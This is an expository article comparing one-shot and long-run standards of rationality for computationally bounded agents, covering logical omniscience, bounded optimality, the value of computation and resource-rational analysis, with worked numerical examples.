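# Learning in the Long Run or Choosing Well at Once: Two Standards of Rationality for Bounded Agents

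## Rational choice when computation is limited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options whose results are uncertain. Its standard account, expected utility theory, does not account for the time, memory or computing speed needed to choose. But every person, firm and computer program is a *bounded agent*, with limits on all of these, and many decisions depend on a calculation that such an agent cannot finish. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for standards of rationality that a bounded agent could meet. Some of these standards apply to the agent's first choice, while others apply only to how it chooses after long experience.

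### A bet on a digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. The definition of pi determines the digit, so anyone who knows the definition has all the information needed to compute it. But known methods need at least on the order of *n* steps to find the *n*-th digit. A machine that carried out 10^18 steps a second would need some 10^82 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

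To apply expected utility theory to a choice, one lists the states *s* that the world might be in, gives each a probability P(*s*), and gives each option *a* a number u(*a*, *s*) for how good its result would be in that state. The expected utility of the option is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*.

A rational agent takes an option with the highest expected utility. In *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Zappia says this rule has dominated economics since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947). He credits the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) with arguing that people should act as though their beliefs were personal probabilities.

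In the bet on pi, an agent that cannot compute the digit cannot use the rule's answer. The digit has only one mathematically possible value, so the probability that it is 1 is either 1 or 0, and so is the expected utility of the first option. Under the rule, the agent should therefore compute the digit, bet on it if it is 1, and take the 0.6 otherwise.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a strong intuition that the agent should take the 0.6 if it lacks the computing power to predict such digits better than chance. The average payoffs support this. If ones and zeros are equally common among remote digits, as they seem to be, always betting on the digit earns 0.5 on average, while always declining earns 0.6. The condition about computing power is needed because, as far as they know, it is an open question whether some shortcut predicts the *n*-th digit better than chance in fewer than about *n*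 steps.

### Logical omniscience

Savage himself raised this difficulty in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth. He asked whether one could improve the theory by accounting for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

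Expected utility theory is hard to apply to agents with limited computation because it assumes *logical omniscience*, the assumption that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave it this name in 1975. An agent that maximizes expected utility may be ignorant of tomorrow's weather, because the probabilities in the formula are its own, but it may not be ignorant of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the resulting optimization problem. Savage's theory replaces perfect foresight with probabilities but still assumes that the agent has the means to solve the problem.

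Decision theorists adopted logical omniscience because it comes with the mathematics of probability, not because they thought it true of anyone. In that mathematics, a logical truth has probability 1 and two logically equivalent statements have the same probability. The Dutch book argument is a well-known argument for following these rules. Suppose that the digit is 0, and that an agent which gives it an even chance of being 1 pays 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if the digit is 1. The agent then loses 0.5 in every logically possible state, and accepting a sure loss looks irrational. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) reduces such arguments to the principle that anyone who can avoid losing money in a bet should do so. The dispute is over whether a bounded agent *can* avoid this loss when it could recognize the loss only by computing the digit. A bookmaker with no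 more computing power than the agent could not pick out the losing tickets either.

Economists also had a more practical motive for assuming perfect rationality. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), they used it as an abstract model from which they could prove theorems about markets in equilibrium.

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. The economist Barton Lipman, who built a model of limited rationality on a related idea, considers this reply the first discussion of the approach. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) lets an agent treat some contradictory states as possible because it has not yet noticed the contradiction. Computing then means discovering that certain states are inconsistent and ruling them out. In his example, an agent can choose either $100 for certain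 or an amount that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read this rule and still not know the amount.

In the bet on pi, an agent of this kind treats two states as possible, one in which the digit is 0 and one in which it is 1. If it gives each a probability of one half, betting on the digit has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent takes the 0.6, which agrees with the intuition. But once logic no longer fixes the probability, something else must constrain it. Otherwise an agent could give a probability of 0.9 to the digit being 1 for no reason, bet on it, and break no rule. MacFie considers the 10^100-th *decimal* digit of pi and says that someone who knows only that it is odd will feel that 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are equally likely. He measures this "deductive uncertainty" by the odds at which the person would bet, and then asks what constraints those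 odds should satisfy.

His answer starts from the observation that the question makes little sense for a single statement. The best probability to give a single mathematical statement is its truth value, 0 or 1. Similarly, there are two very short programs for the single bet on pi, one that always takes the digit and one that always takes the 0.6. One of them is the best possible program and runs instantly, but nobody knows which. When we say that an agent *should* take the 0.6, we are judging a method by how it does over many such bets, or over the many ways that a bet might have turned out for all the agent can tell.

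### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian, two computer scientists, distinguish four properties that people have had in mind when they called an agent rational.

A *perfectly rational* agent, in the classical sense, acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has by then. Because choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, no such agent exists except in trivial environments.

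An agent has *calculative rationality* if it eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate, however long that takes. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. The machine that returns the correct bet on pi after 10^82 seconds is also rational in this sense. Russell and Subramanian think that artificial intelligence researchers had actually studied this kind of rationality, hoping to make their designs fast enough later with approximations and faster methods. They suspect that such designs are a poor starting point, but admit they have no proof.

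An agent with *metalevel rationality* allows for the cost of thinking by finding, for each decision, the best combination of a course of computation and the action it leads to. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished this "type II" rationality, which he defined as maximizing expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account, from the perfect kind, "type I". Suppose the remote digit of pi is replaced by one that the agent can find at a cost of *c*, in the same units as the payoffs. If the agent computes the digit, it has an even chance of finding a 1 and collecting 1 or finding a 0 and collecting 0.6, for an average of 0.8 − *c*. If it does not compute the digit, it takes the 0.6, so computing is worthwhile when *c* is below 0.2. This also makes Savage's complaint precise, but only an agent that lacks logical omniscience can carry out the calculation, because it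 requires assigning a probability of one half to a mathematical statement.

Reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop is called *metareasoning*. Good applied the idea to chess, where each computation extends the tree of possible continuations. With a time limit on each move, a type II rational player explores whichever branches lead it to the best move it could have found before the limit. Russell and Subramanian object that identifying those branches may itself take an extremely large amount of computation, and is often harder than choosing a move. The procedure Good proposed for chess was simple and nearly practical but, by their account, far from optimal. They find it hard to see how a type II rational agent could justify settling for such a procedure within a single decision.

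*Bounded optimality*, which they favour, is a property of programs rather than of actions or computations. A boundedly optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run. The program may or may not include metareasoning, and it may sometimes deliberate badly, as long as no other program for the machine would do better overall. They allow that Good may have meant searching for an agent design that limits the time and computation used in deliberation in general, but his discussions seem to them to be about finding the right deliberation for each decision. Read that way, metalevel rationality coincides with bounded optimality for an agent designed to make a single decision in a single situation.

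Evaluating procedures instead of actions can obscure whether a particular choice was rational. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) describes a traveller who books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. This may be an entirely sensible way to find a room, but it can also lead her to turn down an excellent room at $100 because the hotel is six miles away, and to end up in a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. Herbert Simon, the economist who made bounded rationality a subject of study, counted behaviour as "procedurally rational" when it results from appropriate deliberation, and most theorists of bounded rationality have followed him. Thorstad thinks this erases a distinction worth keeping, since an agent may have good reasons for relying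 on a quick method and still reason and act badly when the method fails.

### Deciding how to decide

The calculation about the cheaper digit assumed that the agent knew *c*, the cost of computing, but the agent might be as unsure of *c* as of the digit. It could stop to estimate *c*, but estimating has a cost too, and the agent would first have to judge whether the estimate was worth having.

Thorstad illustrates the resulting regress with the question of how much to save for retirement this year. In the basic problem, D0, the options are sums of money. But the agent can also deliberate before it picks a sum, so an enlarged problem, D1, includes the ways of deliberating. The agent can also deliberate about which of these to use, which leads to D2, and so on. Any reason to describe the agent's situation as D1 rather than D0 is equally a reason to describe it as D2 rather than D1. Lipman makes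 the point by charging models of limited rationality with inconsistency, since they assume that an agent chooses its actions imperfectly because choosing better takes effort, yet also assume that it chooses its decision procedure perfectly.

Lipman's own answer is that the regress comes to an end, properly understood. He begins with a set of options and writes U for the operation that gives the agent's uncertainty about a set of options, and D for the operation that gives all the options the agent has once it can also take steps to resolve that uncertainty. Each round adds new options, such as doing a calculation or buying a book of algorithms. What he looks for is a fixed point, a set O with

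O = D(U(O)),

to which a further round adds nothing. One round for each whole number is not always enough to reach such a set, but Lipman proves that a longer, "transfinite" sequence of rounds always reaches one. Every way in which the agent could improve its view of its options is then already among the options. It remains only to let the agent take the option that it perceives as best, and Lipman sees no inconsistency in calling that choice optimal.

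Lipman has the economist, rather than the agent, climb this ladder to arrive at a correct model of the agent. His result therefore does more to defend a way of modelling bounded agents than to guide them. Because he allows the agent's perceptions to be badly wrong, the option it perceives as best may be a poor one. Thorstad doubts that the limit describes a problem that bounded agents face, because the effort needed to solve each successive problem rises steeply while the benefit of the added detail soon dwindles. He also reviews results by the economist Philippe Mongin that identify a level, where one exists, above which further reflection always leads to the same final action.

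Two responses to the difficulty lead to different standards of rationality. Russell and Subramanian have a designer choose the agent's program in advance, for all the situations the agent may meet, so the agent only has to run it. Oesterheld and colleagues instead drop the requirement that the agent decide well at the outset, and ask what it could learn from deciding repeatedly.

A *one-shot standard* requires an agent to choose optimally, given its limits, from its first decision on. Bounded optimality is one such standard. It requires the agent's program to have at least as high an expected utility, in its intended environments, as any other program for the same machine. Time spent learning and mistakes made in the meantime count against the program like any other loss.

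A *long-run standard*, or learning-theoretic requirement, concerns how an agent's choices develop over an unending sequence of decisions. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the agent must keep testing the feasible methods of choosing that are forecast to earn more than it expects to earn, and must follow those that earn what was forecast. If it faces an endless series of bets on remote binary digits of pi that it cannot predict, it must eventually treat each digit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it may start with any odds.

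## Bounded optimality, or the best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality is defined by comparing programs, so the definition has to specify which programs to compare and how to score them. Russell and Subramanian do this by describing an agent first by what it does, and then by the machine and program that produce its behaviour.

### Machines, programs and value

From the outside, an agent is a function *f* that assigns an action to every sequence of percepts, that is, to everything the agent has sensed so far. Time runs in steps, and the function gives an action for each step, although the action may be to do nothing while the agent is still thinking. An environment *E* consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule for how the agent's actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. The function and the environment together determine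 a whole history of states, effects(*f*, *E*). A utility function U assigns a number to every such history, and an environment combined with a utility function is a *task environment*. The value of an agent function is the utility of the history it leads to:

V(*f*, *E*) = U(effects(*f*, *E*)).

From the inside, the agent is a machine *M* running an agent program *l*. In each time step the machine carries out a limited number of the program's instructions, updates its memory and puts out an action. A program that needs a thousand steps to reach a decision leaves the agent idle for a thousand steps, during which the world moves on. Running *l* on *M* therefore produces a particular agent function, Agent(*l*, *M*), with all the program's delays built in, and the program has the value of that function:

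V(*l*, *M*, *E*) = U(effects(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*)).

A designer who does not know which environment the agent will meet can give each one a probability p(*E*) and average over the set **E** of them:

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ p(*E*) · V(*l*, *M*, *E*), summed over all *E* in **E**.

Feasible(*M*) is the set of functions that some program for *M* produces. It is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a program for a feasible function must give the right output on time, not just eventually. For example, the correct bet on the 10^100-th binary digit of pi is computable, but a machine that needs 10^82 seconds to calculate the digit can't make the bet that way if the offer expires within a year.

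A perfectly rational agent has the function *f* with the highest value among all functions, feasible or not. A boundedly optimal agent has the program with the highest value among those its machine can run. If L_M is the set of those programs, then

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all *l* in L_M.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess, played under tournament rules on a personal computer against some population of human grandmasters. The perfectly rational function always makes the move with the highest expected score, and they claim that no program can play this way. One can write a program that searches every line of play to its end and then picks the best move, but it would lose on time before it finished the search.

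Some program for the machine must nevertheless be the best. Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of memory for its program. This is 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so the memory has 2^(2^26) possible contents, a number with some 20 million digits. Very few of these are programs that play legal chess, but their number is finite and each has an expected score, so at least one has the highest. Bounded optimality is in this sense satisfiable by definition. Perfect rationality is not, because the best function may lie outside Feasible(*M*), and neither is metalevel rationality, because finding the best course of deliberation may take more computation than the machine can do in time.

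The guarantee is only that a best program exists. Russell and Subramanian do not know which program is best for chess, and nobody could find it by trying them all. An agent can also meet the standard without anyone being able to tell. The definition does not specify who chooses the program or where the probabilities p(*E*) come from.

Which program is best depends largely on those probabilities. If **E** contains only a single bet on a remote digit of pi, the best program is whichever short one gets that digit right. If **E** contains bets on a vast number of such digits, all equally probable and half of them ones, a stored table of digits would help in only a negligible share of the cases. A bounded agent can then do no better than always taking the 0.6, unless there is some unknown shortcut for predicting the digits.

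### Dividing time among computations

To find provably best programs, Russell and Subramanian turn to a much simpler kind of agent. It acts in separate episodes, each of which ends when it takes an action, and the next episode starts afresh. The agent has a stock of decision rules, each of which recommends an action. It knows the time *t* each rule takes to run and the rule's quality *q*, which is the expected reward of the recommended action. In practice an agent would often have to learn these numbers from experience. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order, and when time is up or the sequence ends, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

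Suppose an agent has three rules. Rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. How the agent should use its time depends on how much a delay would hurt the result.

With a *fixed deadline*, an agent gains nothing by acting early and gets no reward if it acts late, so the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. This is rule 2 for a deadline of 6 seconds and rule 3 for 8 seconds.

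With a *fixed time cost*, each second reduces the reward by the same amount *c*, as when a taxi is waiting. Only the best rule in a sequence affects the action, but every rule takes time, so the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest *q* − *ct*. All three rules here yield 0.1 of quality per second. If *c* is 0.05, rule 3 is best, with 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. If *c* is above 0.1, *q* − *ct* is negative for every rule.

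With a *random deadline*, the agent knows only how probable each deadline is, although a signal tells it when the deadline has arrived, so that it can act at once. The value of a program is then an average. For each rule in the sequence, one takes the probability that the deadline comes after that rule has finished but before the next one has, multiplies it by the quality of the best rule finished so far, and adds up the results. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, the three rules give these values:

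| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

In the program that runs rule 1 and then rule 2, for example, rule 1 finishes after 2 seconds and rule 2 after 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3. Adding rule 3 at the end changes nothing, because it could not finish within 10 seconds. The highest value is therefore 0.25, and several programs reach it. Running only the rule of highest quality does worse, because there is a 0.7 probability that the deadline arrives before the rule finishes.

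Running rule 1 first makes no difference in this example. It gives the agent an answer to fall back on between the second and seventh seconds, but it delays rule 2 by 2 seconds, and the gain and the loss cancel exactly because the two rules yield the same quality per second. If rule 1 had a quality of 0.3, running it before rule 2 would raise the value to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than any single rule achieves. So a quick preliminary answer helps when the first seconds of thought are the most productive.

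### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences on a simulated machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. A letter earns 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also send it to a reject bin, which earns at least as much as a wrong bin. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which comes at a random time.

The machine could use 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*). Accuracy is therefore about 59% after one second, 83% after two and 99% after five, so the first few seconds improve accuracy far more than later ones.

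They compared four types of program: the best sequence of networks, the best single network, and two that followed rules of thumb. One rule chose the network that would finish before the next letter in 50% of cases, and the other chose the network that would finish in 90% of cases. Every program could fall back on rejecting the letter.

The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when about six letters arrived each minute, and at that rate the sequence earned about 7% more. At slower rates, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer letters. The 50% rule did as well as the best single network when letters arrived two seconds apart or less, but far worse when they arrived more than five seconds apart. The 90% rule did badly when letters arrived quickly and caught up when they arrived more slowly. Another test kept the average gap between letters at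 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. The sequence did about equally well throughout, and its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became more irregular.

The 7% gain required no extra computing power. However, it comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, and the best sequence is optimal only among programs that run these 40 networks in a fixed order. The comparison excludes programs that use the first network's output to decide whether to run another.

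There is always a best sequence that lists its networks in order of rising quality, so the search can ignore all other orderings, but this still leaves 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by using dynamic programming, which builds the best long sequences out of the best shorter ones and takes on the order of a million steps here. The designer does this work before the agent starts, so it is not counted in the agent's score.

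### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer agents. A small change in the machine can also change which program is best. Computer scientists faced a similar problem when comparing algorithms and responded by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort *n* items grows like *n*² or like *n* log *n*, but not whether one program takes twice as long as another at every size.

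*Asymptotic bounded optimality* (ABO) allows the same kind of slack. Let *n* measure how complex an environment is, and let V\*(*l*, *M*, *n*, **E**) be the lowest value that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. Write *kM* for a version of the machine that is *k* times faster, or has *k* times the memory. In the worst-case form of the definition, *l* is ABO if there are numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

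V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ V\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**).

On sufficiently complex problems, the program running on a machine *k* times better does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. An average-case form drops *n*₀ and compares expected values. The factor *k* applies to the machine because these programs control how long they run, so giving them more time would not have the same effect. The ordinary notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case in which only a correct solution has value, and its value is higher the sooner it arrives.

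The word "asymptotic" here refers to harder problems and faster machines, not to more experience. Neither *k* nor *n* measures how long the agent has been working, so ABO is still a requirement on a program chosen in advance, and a program can meet it without ever getting better at its task.

With this slack, a single program can cope with deadlines of every kind. Russell and Subramanian adapt a construction that Russell published with Shlomo Zilberstein in 1991. The designer finds a good program for each fixed deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the agent runs these programs in order until it has to act. With the three rules from the earlier example, the sequence is nothing for 1 second, rule 1 for 2 seconds, rule 1 again for 4 seconds and rule 3 for 8 seconds.

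On the original machine, this *universal program* finishes rule 1 after 2 seconds, repeats it by 4 seconds, and finishes rule 3 after 11. With a deadline spread evenly over 0 to 10 seconds, its value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, well below the best possible 0.25. On a machine four times faster, it has an action of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. No program on the original machine can have an action of quality 0.2 before 2 seconds, 0.5 before 5 seconds, or 0.7 before 7 seconds. The universal program on the faster machine therefore does at least as well as any program on the original machine, whenever the deadline comes.

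The factor of four does not depend on these particular rules. Suppose the deadline falls at some time *t* between 4 and 8 seconds. The program for 8 seconds is at least as good as anything the agent could have run in time *t*. The original machine finishes that program and all the earlier ones within 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, which is less than 4*t*, so a machine four times faster finishes them before *t*. The same argument works between any two consecutive doublings. If the component programs are only ABO, each with its own constant, the factor is four times the largest constant.

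The agent also needs a way to tell when to stop. A signal at the deadline is enough, but under a fixed time cost there is no such signal, so the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program ends its search. In the mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times faster had higher throughput and accuracy than the best sequence on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

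ABO thus lets a designer write a program without knowing the deadlines it will face, but an agent cannot always obtain a machine four times faster. On the faster machine, with the deadline spread over 10 seconds, the universal program has a value of about 0.55, only slightly below the value of about 0.58 for a program designed for that machine and deadline. On the original machine, the universal program's value is about a third lower than the best program's. An ABO program is therefore soundly designed, but it is not guaranteed to do well on the machine the agent actually has.

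### The value of a computation

Russell and Subramanian's definition has no separate penalty for computation, so thinking hurts the agent only through what happens in the world while it thinks. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) distinguish two traditions in game theory: Abraham Neyman limited what an agent can compute, while Ariel Rubinstein penalized it for what it does compute. Bounded optimality belongs with Neyman's approach, but several related theories include an explicit penalty instead.

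Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper he first presented in 1987, describes the net value of running a computation as

V_c = F(V_o, V_i, φ).

Here V_o is the value of the better information from the computation, V_i is the drawback of the computation itself, such as delay, and φ is background information about how the two interact. His example is a system deciding whether to give a costly treatment to a patient in intensive care with breathing problems. The longer it computes, the more precisely it knows the probability that the patient has a certain condition. But the patient is gasping for breath, so Horvitz multiplies the value of the information by a factor that falls with time. The product rises at first, peaks and then declines, and the system should stop at the peak, even though computing longer would give a more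 precise answer. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the factor falls faster, and a cruder method that gives useful results early can overtake one that is more precise in the long run.

Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for choosing, from the available methods, the one that maximizes V_c for the problem at hand. Russell and Subramanian instead evaluate one program over all the problems it may be given. Horvitz knew that choosing a method also takes computation, and he accepted that the system would need fixed limits on this higher-level reasoning to avoid an infinite regress.

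Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the same idea for single steps of reasoning. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes their definition, the *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it carries out that computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then acts. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, treat this as a decision problem of its own. If each computation costs *c* and the agent stops after *N* of them, the value of its policy for choosing computations is

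E[max μ_i − *cN*],

where μ_i is the expected utility of option *i* given everything the agent has computed by the time it stops, and the maximum is over the options.

For the digit of pi that a single computation reveals, that computation has a value of 0.2 − *c*. Hay and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If each step of a longer calculation of the digit reduced the agent's utility by 0.01, an optimal agent would take at most 20 steps on average, though it may take more in particular cases. Hay and colleagues construct a problem in which the evidence can keep cancelling out. Computing remains worthwhile for as long as this lasts, so the agent may end up losing more utility by computing than the decision was worth.

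Looking ahead over whole sequences of computations takes a lot of computation, so Russell and Wefald proposed an approximation in which the agent considers only one further computation at a time. This tends to make it stop too early. Suppose finding the digit takes two steps, each of which lowers utility by 0.05, and the first step alone reveals nothing. The agent expects only a loss of 0.05 from the first step, so it never begins, although both steps together would give a net gain of 0.1. Hay and colleagues show that the approximation never errs in the other direction, since whenever it has the agent compute, the optimal policy does too.

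Even the optimal policy in this theory need not be boundedly optimal, because the formula includes a penalty for each computation but not for the work of choosing which to perform. For one simple kind of problem, Hay and colleagues show that working out the optimal policy takes time proportional to 1/*c*², so it is hardest when the penalty *c* is small and there are many computations to choose from. A designer can sometimes work out the policy beforehand and store it in the agent's program. When that is impossible, a program with a crude rule for when to stop thinking may well be better than one that uses careful metareasoning.

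### Choosing a machine when computation has a price

The computer scientists Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, combine the choice of a program with an explicit charge. The agent chooses a Turing machine *m*, which is a standard mathematical model of a computer program, and evaluates it by

Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) · u(*s*, *t*, *m*(*s*, *t*), C(*m*, *s*, *t*)), summed over all *s* and *t*.

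In this formula, *t* is the agent's input, *s* is the state of the world, *m*(*s*, *t*) is the action the machine outputs, and C is a number that measures the machine's complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or even the difficulty of finding the program. As in Lipman's model, the states may include contradictory ones, so the agent can be unsure what the machine will output or how long it will take.

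This allows Halpern and Pass to assign a value to information that only makes a computation easier. Suppose a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits and the agent has time for 2^20 attempts, about a million. Someone offers to sell it the first 20 digits. These contain no information about what is in the safe, so they are worth nothing on the usual account of the value of information. But they raise the agent's chance of opening the safe in time from about one in a million to certainty.

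Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, extend the framework to games, where player i's utility u_i(*t*, *a*, *c*) depends on all the players' inputs *t*, actions *a* and complexities *c*. They begin with a one-player game in which the player must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If the computation needed to test the number lowers the player's utility by more than the extra dollar raises it, the best machine gives up on every input.

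But suppose the number is prime. The best machine for that input prints "prime" without calculating and collects $2. In ordinary games, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input that can occur, but that is not true here. The bet on pi has the same structure.

With several players, a best choice of machines may not exist. Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors in which using a machine that plays a fixed move lowers a player's payoff by 1, and using one that randomizes lowers it by 2. A player who randomizes would do better with a machine that always plays the move that beats the opponent's most likely one, because this avoids the larger reduction. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them would want to switch. So the game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. Russell and Subramanian's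 guarantee that a best program exists for one agent in a fixed set of environments therefore does not extend to agents whose best programs depend on one another.

Penalizing computation can also create equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium for players with unlimited computation is to defect in every round. Halpern and Pass penalize memory use and assume that players value later rewards less. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, becomes an equilibrium if the game is long enough. A player can gain by departing from it only with extra memory, for example to count the rounds and defect in the last one. In Halpern and Pass's version, this defection earns 5 points instead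 of 3, but in a long enough game the 2 extra points come so late that they are worth less than the penalty for the extra memory.

This flexibility is also a weakness because, as Halpern and Pass point out, a high enough cost on every alternative makes any computable strategy optimal. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a bother. This is plausible, but it explains the behaviour only if there is separate evidence about the costs. They also assume that the players know what every machine costs, and they leave out the cost of working out which machine is best. They consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the game.

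### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to human psychology. In their definition, the machine is a brain *B*, the programs are the minds that this brain could implement, and the resource-rational mind is

*m*\* = argmax E[u(life history)], over all minds *m* that are feasible for *B*,

where the expectation is over the lives that a person with mind *m* might lead in environment *E*. Apart from the change of machine, this is Russell and Subramanian's definition. No psychologist can calculate it for a whole life, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic, or simple method of deciding, for each kind of episode:

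*h*\* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(*t*_h, ρ, λ)] }, over all heuristics *h* that *B* can execute.

The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (*t*_h), which mental resources it uses (ρ), and how much those resources would be worth in other uses (λ). With a constant cost per second, benefit minus cost becomes *q* − *ct*, the quantity that the best rule maximizes under a fixed time cost. For people with limited information about their environment, Lieder and Griffiths average this difference over the environments consistent with that information.

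Nobody has to solve these equations before making a decision. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found good heuristics for most situations, and that a person usually applies them. They do not expect the heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because the processes that found them have limits too.

In this way they hope to derive heuristics from a principle of optimality. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a rival school, associated with Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, that would replace general principles of optimality with collections of simple heuristics. Lieder and Griffiths cite a result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that taking the first option that is good enough is boundedly optimal for certain problems in which information is costly, provided the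 threshold for "good enough" adapts to the problem. A traveller who books the first adequate hotel room may be following such a rule.

A resource-rational analysis starts from the problem that a mental ability solves. The psychologist assumes a set of elementary mental operations and the resources each one uses, works out the best method built from these operations, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the psychologist revises the assumptions and tries again. Halpern and Pass's observation about resource use applies here too, since enough revisions could make almost any behaviour look optimal.

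The method can nevertheless show that people fall short. In one type of experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and they earn more the faster they collect correct answers. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen found that people gather more evidence before answering than researchers calculate they should, although psychologists have often concluded that people decide too quickly. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to tell how resource-rational people are. They offer the analysis as a way to build models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging human decisions.

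## The argument against requiring optimal choice from the start

Oesterheld and colleagues think it naive to hope for a theory that tells an agent how best to use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours on a particular computer, on any problem. They think the same of a theory that gives practical odds for betting on an unproved statement such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They write that such a theory "cannot exist". They require only that an agent learn, over many decisions, to choose approximately optimally, so it need not bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi "out-of-the-box".

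They do not prove that the stronger theory is impossible, but they do remark that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. They say that agents meeting the criterion they propose are not hard to design, but behave reasonably only in the limit. The following argument is a reconstruction from such remarks and from related literature, and they might not accept every step.

1. A standard of rationality must be one that a bounded agent can meet.
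2. For a single problem, the best program simply outputs the right answer, so requiring the best program brings back logical omniscience.
3. Averaging over many problems avoids this, but then the verdict depends on how probable each problem is.
4. Even for an agreed set of probabilities, finding the best program is usually intractable, meaning that it takes far more computation than anyone has.
5. No program is best on every problem, so nobody can escape the need for probabilities by finding one that is.

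The conclusion is that a theory of rationality cannot require a bounded agent to choose optimally from its first decision. At most, the theory can require the agent to learn.

### Ability and knowledge

The first premise applies the principle that "ought" implies "can" to thinking, as Thorstad (2023) defends in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*. A person is not required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, because she can't, and in his view the same holds for a calculation that her mind cannot perform. Many theories of ideal rationality set such limits aside. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, for example, imagines an angel inside the thinker's head who knows all her mental states and does any calculation she needs.

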